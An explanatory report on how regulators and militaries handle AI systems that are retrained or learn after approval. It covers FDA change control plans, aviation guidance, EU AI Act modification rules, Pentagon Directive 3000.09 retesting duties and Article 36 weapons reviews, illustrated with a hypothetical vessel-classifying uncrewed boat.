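IMVARIA had already tested version 1 on these 300 patients. None of them were in the training data, but reusing the group for every future version would gradually make the results less reliable. The scans come from collections that hospitals and clinical trials built between 2005 and 2018, so the comparison shows little about how version 2 performs on today's patients and scanners. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

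### Do change plans work?

Only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined these devices in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, and Eglovitch (2026) reports the figures in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher figure for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, 2023 and 2025 together would account for only 15 plans. The two studies probably differ in which devices or plans they counted, but both found that most manufacturers do not use such plans.

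Dabek and colleagues call the low use of these plans a missed opportunity to improve devices, and conclude that there must be barriers nobody has identified yet. Their study counts plans but does not measure whether devices with plans improved more or harmed fewer patients. Fibresolve shows that a manufacturer can prepare and test an update within a plan. A plan might also save time, since the FDA took four months to review Fibresolve's plan and could take about as long to review a separate application for each update.

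Showing that patients benefit would require data on how well devices perform over several years. The FDA's adverse event database cannot supply this data because, as *AEGIS* points out, manufacturers do not have to report a gradual loss of accuracy. Outsiders also cannot always check what a plan permits. Of the plans Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% had a public list of planned changes, but only 72% had a public impact assessment.

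### Frozen models in aviation

The usual standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, does not cover machine learning, as He and Schumann note. EASA has therefore written separate guidance for learned systems, which covers models that developers train and freeze before approval.

He and Schumann list some of the objectives from EASA's 2021 version. An applicant should:

- record the operating conditions that determined the choice of data;
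- give a measurable guarantee of generalisation;
- provide evidence that the training process is reproducible;
- evaluate the trained model on test data;
- assess the effect of any later optimisation, such as rounding the weights.

After retraining, the record of operating conditions could still apply, but the applicant would need new evidence for the guarantee, the test results and any optimisation. Reproducibility may be hard to show, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can determine whether a network groks (begins to generalise long after fitting its training data).

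The FAA likewise requires safety assurance for each retrained version and leaves learning in operation to research. Neither agency's guidance includes a way to approve an airliner with a neural network whose weights change in flight. NASA flew an F-15 with such networks, but on research flights with test pilots and a conventional control system as backup.

Manufacturers also lack an agreed method for meeting the regulators' objectives. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its US counterpart, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The planned standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and slides from SAE International (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that month, still listed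 the standard as under development, though it may have been published since.

Publishing the standard would not settle whether systems may learn in flight. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a separate document, with a target date of June 2027, on the standard's gaps on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports uncertainty about how to certify even frozen models with confidence, although its research ended in 2024.

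### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on change apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy and human oversight.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

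Suppose the provider of a hiring tool plans to retrain it every month on new applications, with fixed limits on the error rate for each group of applicants. A retrained version that stays within those limits needs no new assessment. But the tool probably needs a new assessment if the provider starts using it to decide which employees to dismiss.

A plan for predetermined changes under the EU AI Act resembles an FDA plan but may involve much less outside scrutiny. The FDA reviews every plan, whereas the providers of many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, carry out the Act's conformity assessment themselves. The same company could write the plan and decide that it is good enough. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act also does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider might argue that "regular retraining to improve accuracy" is a predetermined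 change, although this wording would allow almost any change.

Article 15(4) requires providers to design systems that keep learning so as to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. If the hiring tool learns from the careers of the people an employer hires, for example, it gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have done, so a bias against one group could persist. The provider could have people review a random sample of rejected applications and add their judgements to the training data. The Act sets no numerical limit on the effects of feedback loops.

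None of these obligations apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems only days before most of them were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
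|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education or migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on sale by these dates are mostly exempt under Article 111(2) until their design changes significantly. This protects existing users from sudden disruption but also gives providers a reason to postpone improvements. The Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law and excludes systems intended only for military use, so it would not cover the patrol ship's camera.

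### Dynamic certification

An FDA plan lets a model change while its intended use stays the same. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that regulators also revise where and how a system may be used as they learn more about it. Each permission would cover one use in one context. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that starts with permission to fly over the countryside in daylight. The regulator could add night flights or busier areas if the drone flies safely, and take permissions away if its performance gets worse.

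They also describe how a delivery robot might go through the process:

1. In early-stage testing, the developers write a formal model of the robot's design and required behaviour, and test the robot in simulation. This can reveal conflicts early, such as a demand for fast deliveries and a rule against speeding through crowds.
2. In transitional testing, they try the real robot in a controlled area, such as a closed-off part of a city. They deliberately create situations in which it is likely to fail.
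3. In confirmatory testing, the robot makes deliveries in the city under close supervision. The results improve the formal model and help the regulator decide what to allow next.

The idea comes from medicine, where regulators often approve a drug for a narrow group of patients and extend the approval later. But a drug's chemical composition stays the same while the evidence about it builds up. If the robot keeps learning, its first thousand safe deliveries are evidence about weights it no longer has. The comparison with drugs therefore fits a robot with frozen weights much better than one that adapts online.

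*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) suggests that after a change, developers need only test the parameters that changed and run regression tests on the rest. This could work well for a change like a lower speed limit. But retraining a neural network may alter every weight, so developers cannot assume that it affects only the part of the task they wanted to improve.

The delivery robot is hypothetical. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that regulators could not use the method properly without better simulations, better measures of uncertainty and more precise standards. They warn that without these, dynamic certification could become a checklist for the "deploy and monitor" approach, which they think leads to repeated failures.

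### Cost, triggers and responsibility

Testing every context separately takes many flights. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a drone fails on fewer than 1% of flights in each context. As with the vessel images, each context then needs 299 independent trials without a failure. Countryside and town, by day and by night, make four contexts and 1,196 flights. Separate permissions for dry weather, rain and snow raise this to 12 contexts and 3,588 flights. The developers would have to repeat these flights for every retrained version, unless they could show that some of the old results still applied.

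Change plans cost less to carry out because they cover fewer changes, but the manufacturer has to design tests for updates it may never make. A small company might reasonably prefer to apply again when it needs to make a change. This could be one of the barriers that Dabek and colleagues did not identify.

It can also be unclear when a change is large enough to require a new approval, especially with online adaptation, because each update may be too small to matter on its own. If a system starts with an error rate of 0.7% and every update adds 0.01 percentage points, it reaches a limit of 1% after 30 updates. If regulators judged each update separately, they would never require a new approval. They can avoid this by comparing the current system with the one they approved, as the FDA recommends, and by stating the limit as a number.

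Responsibility is simplest when one company makes all the changes. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer must follow the protocol and monitor the results. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. A hospital that deliberately retrained a diagnostic model outside the provider's plan could therefore take on those duties.

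Responsibility is less clear if the model learns automatically from the hospital's patients. The provider wrote the learning rule and the hospital supplied the data, but neither chose the resulting weights. Responsibility would probably stay with the provider if the hospital used the system as instructed, since ordinary use does not obviously count as modifying it. If the hospital had entered careless corrections for months, the provider would have a stronger argument that the hospital was partly to blame. To settle such a dispute, investigators would need a record of the updates and the data behind them, and a copy of the weights in use when the harm occurred.

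## What must the US military retest when a system changes?

The Pentagon's rules apply when the camera network on an American navy patrol ship changes. The FDA's change plans and the EU's AI Act do not cover naval patrol ships. The main rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Manual 5000.101, governs realistic trials of systems that use AI. Both require new tests after a change, but neither sets an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of tests.

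The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the rules described here are those of January 2023.

### Which weapons the directive covers

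Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons. If the ship's camera only shows its labels to the watch officers, it is probably outside the directive, even though an officer might open fire because of a label. Connecting the same network to a weapon changes this:

- If the network points out military vessels to a gun crew and an officer selects the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous.
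- If an uncrewed boat searches an area and attacks any vessel that its network labels as military, the weapon is autonomous, because it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some autonomous ones, such as a gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises it. The exemptions cover only this senior review, so the testing rules still apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

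The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise by deciding where and when to launch the boat. It does not require a human operator in the loop, though people often misdescribe it. For example, a Pentagon official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Whether the uncrewed boat counts as one determines whether senior officials review it.

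### Operating states and the transition matrix

Before a weapon enters full service, military testers try it in realistic conditions, a stage called initial operational testing. After that, the service that owns the weapon must test any further change to make sure it has not degraded "critical safety features". The testers should automate these tests where feasible and must identify any new operating states.

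The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". The uncrewed boat might have four states: searching, tracking a vessel, attacking it and returning to base. A state transition matrix shows how the system can move between them:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
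| Attack | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

The Pentagon's operational test office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, can order tests of each new or revised state. If the matrix changes, the office may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. For example, engineers might save a few seconds by letting the boat attack straight from a search, without tracking the vessel first. This changes one entry in the matrix from "no" to "yes", and the boat may have to go through full trials again.

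This scheme suits conventional software better than neural networks. Version 2 of the vessel network mislabels 9.5% of ferries, compared with 0.5% for version 1. With version 2 installed, the boat still has the same four states and the same possible moves between them, so nothing in the table changes. But if the boat tracked 40 ferries on a patrol, it would now attack 3.8 of them on average instead of 0.2.

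A matrix of probabilities would show the problem, because the entry for moving from tracking a ferry to attacking it would rise from 0.005 to 0.095. However, the directive defines the matrix by the system's "ability" to change state, which better fits a table of yes-or-no entries. An engineer could therefore follow the definition carefully and still conclude that version 2 doesn't need a test of the whole weapon.

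The broadest reading of the definition does not help either, because it would create more states than anyone could test. If the operating state included every weight, any retraining would create a new state, and a network that learned at sea would enter a new one with each update.

The general duty to test any change still applies to version 2. How much that duty achieves depends on what counts as a critical safety feature, which the directive does not define. If the developers count only the stop command and the limits on where the boat can go, version 2 passes. They should also count the boat's ability to recognise a ferry, because one of the directive's stated purposes is to prevent failures that lead to unintended engagements.

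The directive requires the best means of testing available to the department but doesn't specify a method, so a proof could be part of the evidence. If the developers had already calculated a safe box of weights for the boat's network, they could show that version 2's weights lie inside it and focus their tests on whatever the proof does not cover, such as vessels from another coast.

These rules are hard to apply to online adaptation. Taken literally, the duty to test "any further changes" would require a test after every weight update, which is impossible if the boat learns during a patrol. The senior officials could instead approve a learning process with fixed limits, much as the FDA can approve a change plan. The directive neither provides for this nor forbids it.

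### Monitoring

The service must also monitor a weapon in use to find out when a change in its design or surroundings calls for more tests. Before the service fields the weapon, the senior officials check that someone will watch for changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and how people use the weapon.

This duty also applies when a system's surroundings or use change but its weights do not, so the directive goes further than a rule that applies only when the developer issues a new version. If the uncrewed boat moves to a coast where the ferries are grey, or its operators start sending it out at night, the monitoring should prompt new tests.

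The duty is harder to carry out, because detecting a rise in errors usually requires correct labels. The boat can bring its images back for people to label. A missile destroys its camera on impact, so it would have to transmit its images before then, and an enemy may jam the signal. The directive does not specify how many labelled images are enough or how quickly an alarm must come.

### When a changed algorithm needs a new senior review

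Three officials approve an autonomous weapon before it enters service: the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A modified version needs a new review if it differs substantially from the approved one in any of five respects, and falls outside the approval as a result:

- its algorithms
- its missions
- the environments it will operate in
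- its targets
- the countermeasures its users expect from an enemy

The word "algorithms" is hard to interpret for a learned system. The Department of Defense manual defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining on new images produces a new model with the same algorithm, so retraining might never trigger a review. But the directive requires tests to confirm that "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which suggests that retraining changes the algorithm. The second reading makes more sense, because the weights determine which vessels the boat attacks.

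Applied to the boat, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Change | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more images of fishing boats, for the same waters and targets | Probably not, unless the boat's behaviour changes substantially |
| Retraining to attack armed speedboats as well as warships | Yes, if the approval covered only warships |
| Sending the boat to a coast with grey ferries | Probably, if those waters differ substantially from the approved ones |
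| Retraining because an enemy has begun to disguise warships as ferries | Probably, if the reviewers had not expected this |
| Letting a gun fire without an officer selecting the target | Yes, unless the new use is exempt |

Under the directive, a modified weapon is compared with the approved version, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. This guards against a build-up of small changes, provided somebody notices them. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when the service asks.

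In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review and its criteria. The waiver does not cover the separate section on testing or the service's duty to have lawyers examine a modified weapon. If a commander wanted version 2 immediately, the service could therefore skip the three officials' approval but would still have to test version 2. In practice, those officials would no longer be checking that the tests took place.

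According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the 2026 defence act now requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees. Each report must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected duration.

### What testers must plan for

Manual 5000.101 deals more directly with learning. It also applies to AI systems that are not weapons, so it could cover the camera that only advises an officer. Testers must describe any unexpected behaviour that emerges "as the AI-enabled or autonomous DoD system learns and changes its behavior". This is the clearest statement in either document that a system may change after passing its first test.

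The test plan must state when, how and how often the developers train each model, and whether any training takes place during the tests. Retraining during the tests can undermine the results. Suppose the vessel classifier labels 299 civilian vessels without an error, which is normally enough to show that it meets the 1% limit. If the developers retrained it after the first 150 vessels, the old version has 150 correct results and the new one has 149. Each set is only enough to show an error rate below about 2%, and the old version is no longer in use.

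Other duties cover the years after release. The main ones, with examples for the vessel classifier, are:

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Set criteria in advance that will trigger new operational tests | New weights, a new camera, or a labelled error rate above 1% |
| Explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests | Report the results for ferries separately, so that a better average cannot hide them |
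| Enable timely detection of data drift | Compare each month's mix of vessels with the tested mix |
| Support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode | Keep version 1 on board, or switch the labels off |
| Reduce the risk that data met in use will harm the model's behaviour | Check officers' corrections before training on them |

The manual also splits the test data into two datasets. Developers and testers share one so that they measure performance in the same way. The testers withhold the other, called the independent test dataset, from the developers. It must contain no image that the developers used for training or for their own tests, and it should include unfamiliar conditions. The testers may add to this dataset over time, as they would have to for a camera that moves between coasts.

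Two smaller requirements cover problems that testing a single network would miss. Testers must allow for the possibility that training twice on the same data produces different models, as Ootani's experiments on grokking showed. They must also consider how converting a model for different hardware affects it.

One of the manual's suggested methods is differential testing, which treats disagreements between similar systems as possible faults. The paired comparison of versions 1 and 2 is a simple form of this.

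The manual describes what testers should plan for, but each programme has to choose its own numbers. One programme could require a new trial when the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points and another only when it doubles, and both would have set a trigger for retesting.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, so it covers the vessel classifier. But as issued in December 2024, it excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It would not cover the air-combat agents on the X-62A, which learned by trial and error, or an assistant built on a large language model.

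NOTUS reports that models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets in conflicts like the war in Iran. If someone builds a language model into a weapon, the directive's general testing rules still apply, because they contain no such exclusion. If the model only advises the people who select targets, neither the directive nor the manual clearly requires a retest when the model changes.

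### The case for retraining in wartime

In its memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but does not specify which barriers are unnecessary. It also demands rigorous testing. It argues that America's competitors already use autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months and that the United States must be able to respond to its adversaries' new capabilities.

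The Pentagon is reorganising with the same aim. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and adapting them.

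Even the 2023 directive treats slow retraining as a safety problem. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that its developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the uncrewed boat starts attacking ferries, each week of delay in correcting it puts more ferries in danger.

War makes the choice harder, because waiting can also do harm. Suppose an enemy starts disguising its missile boats as fishing boats, and the network in service recognises only 40% of them. A unit retrains the network overnight, and the new version recognises 85%. If one disguised boat approaches each day and formal tests take 20 days, the old version will miss 12 boats during the tests, while the new one would have missed three.

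But the new version may also have become more likely to mistake real fishing boats for missile boats. If the unit also meets 30 real fishing boats a day, it would meet 600 over the 20 days. An error rate of 1% would mean six attacks on civilians, and 5% would mean 30. The unit would quickly notice that the new version catches more missile boats, but would not know about the extra mistakes without a test.

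Letting units test their own updates could shorten the delay. If the new version mislabels 5% of fishing boats, a test on 59 fresh images has a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake, and the unit could collect those images in two days. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 images without a mistake, which would take ten days to collect. A unit could therefore rule out the worst versions quickly but would have to keep testing the others while it used them.

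Testing at unit level would also mean that the people who need the update judge it, and the officers who label the test images may have labelled the training images too and made the same mistakes in both. A central test office could help by keeping the independent dataset ashore. Each unit would send in its new weights and receive only a pass or a fail, with an order to return to the old version after a failure. This would work only while the unit had a connection, and a unit that kept submitting new versions would eventually get a bad one through by luck.

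One rule in the memorandum would make retesting easier by requiring the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A supplier could not then replace the vessel network without the knowledge of the Navy, which might otherwise notice the change only when the network made mistakes. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security by early October 2026, including methods for keeping systems reliable in service.

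### Objections to a faster process

In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warns that a rushed revision of the directive could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also argues that an ally might respond to such an incident by barring American forces from its bases or airspace. This would give an adversary a reason to cause an incident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded hastily.

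An adversary could exploit wartime retraining by disguising a few warships as ferries, which could lead a unit to train a network that attacks real ferries. A test on recent images from the same waters might not reveal the problem if the unit had mislabelled some of those images in the confusion. This is a good reason to include older, independent images in every test, however urgent the update.

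Gallego sent Hegseth a letter with six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had staff working on civilian harm from autonomous weapons. He asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported that he had not received a reply about a week after sending the letter.

Michael Horowitz, who led work on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official under President Biden, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that his team wrote the current text to accommodate new technology. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target, but they notice a missed warship more readily than a small rise in the risk to ferries, so that interest may not lead them to test for both.

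### The defence bill and the test office

Congress could settle some of these questions by law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version of the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would turn the directive's senior review into law and set criteria for testing. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which would help investigators find out whether an update had caused a mistake. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. If several units retrained their networks separately, this record could reveal a fault that no single unit had seen often enough to recognise.

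The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more freedom. It required the department to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House draft also called for guidelines on AI that recommends or influences decisions about the use of force. These guidelines could cover the ship's camera even if it only advised an officer.

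None of this was law by early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a negotiated text on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate versions released that day still differed. The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes sections on regional test hubs, a shared repository for testing and an alternative test pathway for some programmes. The hubs might bring professional testers closer to the units that need quick updates.

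Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the operational test office by two-thirds, although the Senate bill would give the office the job of making sure that autonomous weapons work as expected. The services' own test agencies carry out the trials, so a cut would not stop testing. But the operational test office decides when a new operating state needs extra tests, approves test plans for the largest programmes and rules on exceptions to the manual for the systems it oversees. With a third of its budget, it could order fewer retests even if the rules did not change.

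## Can a weapon that learns be reviewed under the law of war?

The Pentagon's rules bind only the American military. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires most countries to check that a new weapon is lawful. Lawyers can review a frozen model, then review any new version that behaves differently. Online adaptation is much harder to review because the weapon can change between the review and the attack.

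### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This treaty duty binds only states that have joined the Protocol, which the United States and Türkiye have not. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, an Asser Institute paper (Kwik, 2025), reports growing agreement that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains a basic version of the same duty. But it describes compliance as generally low, and few states reveal how they carry out reviews. Each state judges its own weapons, and no international body checks the results.

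Lawyers disagree about which systems need a review. An uncrewed boat that attacks vessels by itself is clearly a weapon, but a camera used only to advise a watch officer may not count as a "means or method of warfare". Kwik assumes that reviews should cover such advisory systems too.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross explains that the law of war prohibits weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Kwik writes that many lawyers think the review concerns only the weapon's normal expected use. A reviewer does not have to predict every shot, but for the uncrewed boat, they would need to know which civilian vessels it mistakes for warships, how often, and in which waters. The law sets no maximum error rate. The reviewer can attach conditions,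 such as a ban on using the boat near ferry routes.

The commander who launches the boat has to predict more, because in the ICRC's view commanders must assess in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. With version 1 of the network, which mislabels 0.5% of ferries, the boat would attack about one ferry every five patrols if it met 40 ferries on each patrol. If it met only four, on shorter patrols in quieter waters, it would attack about one every 50 patrols. Limits on time and place can therefore reduce the danger without any change to the network, but the calculation holds only if the error rate stays at 0.5% after launch.

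### When retraining makes a weapon new

Article 36 does not define "new", so states have written their own rules on when to repeat a review. Kwik cites those of Australia, Belgium and the UK. The UK has also had a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, since 2024, but a national policy cannot replace the treaty duty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, proposes another trigger. Applied to the uncrewed boat, the four rules would probably work out like this:

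| What triggers another review | Corrected label | Armed speedboats added as targets | Online adaptation at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adaptation or modification (Australia) | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes, after every update |
| A change in use or capability (UK) | Only if behaviour changes | Yes | Once capability changes |
| Relevant new information (Belgium) | Only if the correction reveals a wider problem | Probably | When monitoring reveals a problem |
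| A significant effect on targeting or on the expected effects (UN draft) | Only if the effect is significant | Yes | Once the changes add up to a significant effect |

**A corrected label.** Suppose the developers find a photo of a ferry labelled as a warship, correct it and retrain the network. One label among thousands should make little difference, and Kwik thinks lawyers often overstate the effect of small changes in the weights. But retraining can alter a network in ways unrelated to the correction, so the developers need to test the new version before anyone can say whether the old review still applies. If the boat is no more likely to attack any type of civilian vessel, a new legal review would add little. If it has become more likely to attack ferries, as with version 2, the lawyers should review it again.

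**An added target class.** Teaching the boat to attack armed speedboats calls for a new review under almost any rule. A test of image recognition also cannot settle whether a particular speedboat is a lawful target. A warship is a military target by nature, but a civilian speedboat becomes one only through its use, for example while it carries soldiers. It may be civilian again the next day and look the same. The reviewer might therefore require an officer to approve each attack on a speedboat, however accurate the network is.

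**Online adaptation.** If the boat learns during a patrol, there is no new version to send to the lawyers. Kwik quotes Boulanin and colleagues' warning that such learning could make a review "invalid immediately upon the use of the system". Under the strictest rule, a boat that updates its weights 100 times on a patrol would need 100 reviews, and each might still miss the combined effect of many small changes.

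The lawyers could instead review the learning process and its limits. They might approve the boat only while its weights stay within safe bounds, and only in waters the proof covers. A simpler solution is to collect images at sea but retrain the network only ashore, so that lawyers can review each new version.

### A ban, repeated review or existing law

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. As an example, it cites machine learning that changes a weapon's functioning after activation, which it says could make the weapon indiscriminate by nature. Its best argument, which follows from the commander's duty, is that someone who approves an attack at noon has judged the weapon as it was at noon, so if the weapon then learns, that judgement may not cover a strike at six.

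It is hard to decide how predictable a weapon must be. A boat that can adjust only its brightness settings, within fixed limits, may be more predictable than one running a frozen network in unfamiliar waters. The word "sufficiently" allows for this distinction but doesn't set a threshold. The proposal also allows retraining between missions, as long as users can predict what each new version will do.

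Under the re-review rules in Australia, Belgium and the UK, a change to a weapon is a reason to review it again, not to ban it. This preserves the military advantage of learning. Kwik compares it with a spam filter, which has to keep adapting because spammers do. An enemy who finds a disguise that fools a frozen network can keep using it until the developers release an update. But repeated review protects civilians only if it keeps pace with the changes, which is realistic for monthly updates but not for updates every few minutes.

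Russia argues that existing law is enough. Its delegate told a September 2026 meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war causes. The United States also opposes a new binding treaty.

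The law of war already applies to these weapons, and the ICRC agrees, but the law does not specify when an update requires a review or what evidence the reviewer needs. If two states made the same change to the same boat, one could test it for months while the other did nothing, and both could believe they had met their obligations. Austria warned at the same meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

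### The UN negotiations

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

The expert group's draft of December 2025 said that states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This would prevent the uncrewed boat from extending its patrol area or adding speedboats to its target list. It might not prevent a more likely failure, in which the boat has orders to attack warships and learning at sea makes the network label more ferries as warships, because the orders would not have changed. The draft's separate paragraph on reviewing modifications fits this case better, but does not make clear whether a change the weapon makes to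 itself counts as a modification.

The draft also said only that states "should" carry out legal reviews. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, pointed out in March that Article 36 already makes them a legal duty. By the group's last session, the paragraph on reviews used "must". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted "must" on the understanding that it only reflected each state's existing obligations. The stronger wording may therefore change very little for a state outside the Protocol.

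The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a summer draft that required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, so the summer draft is not a reliable guide to the adopted text.

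A change of wording in the adopted report could greatly widen the duty to review. The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, points out that the components of a network can change from one attack to the next. If the patrol ship's camera sent its labels to the uncrewed boat, retraining the camera would change what the boat attacks, even with no change to the boat itself. The post suggests that such components might need an Article 36 review, but says it is unclear whether the group intended this.

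Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports wide support for using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, but the review conference in November did not start them. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", left open whether it would be binding, and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The conference therefore created no binding rule on weapons that change in use, and either country can block one in future talks under the convention.

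### Iterative assessment

A weapon can also turn out to be unlawful without changing. Kwik gives the invented example of a drone that mistakes civilians for targets when it sees a traditional clothing pattern from a certain angle. The fault existed during the review, but nobody found it. Several platoons report mistaken attacks during a month-long operation, and each treats them as accidents. Freezing the model would not have helped, and a rule that requires a review only after a modification would not have applied. Belgium's rule might have applied, because it covers new information.

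Kwik's answer is iterative assessment, which continues after the weapon enters service:

1. Lawyers approve the weapon provisionally, on the evidence available at the time, and may restrict its use.
2. Units monitor the results of attacks, including harm to civilians, and report them to each other and to their superiors.
3. Commanders respond to a suspected fault at once, before anyone has fully explained it.
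4. The lawyers use the reports to confirm, restrict or withdraw their approval.

The third step requires the most judgement. In the drone example, a commander could reasonably stop using the drones, send them only where surveillance has found no local civilians, or keep them for defence in places without civilians. Checking only for distinctive clothing would be unreasonable, because the commander has no proof that clothing is the cause. Similarly, if three uncrewed boats each attacked a grey ferry, their commanders should keep the boats away from all ferries until engineers had found the fault, since the cause might be the ferries' shape rather than their colour.

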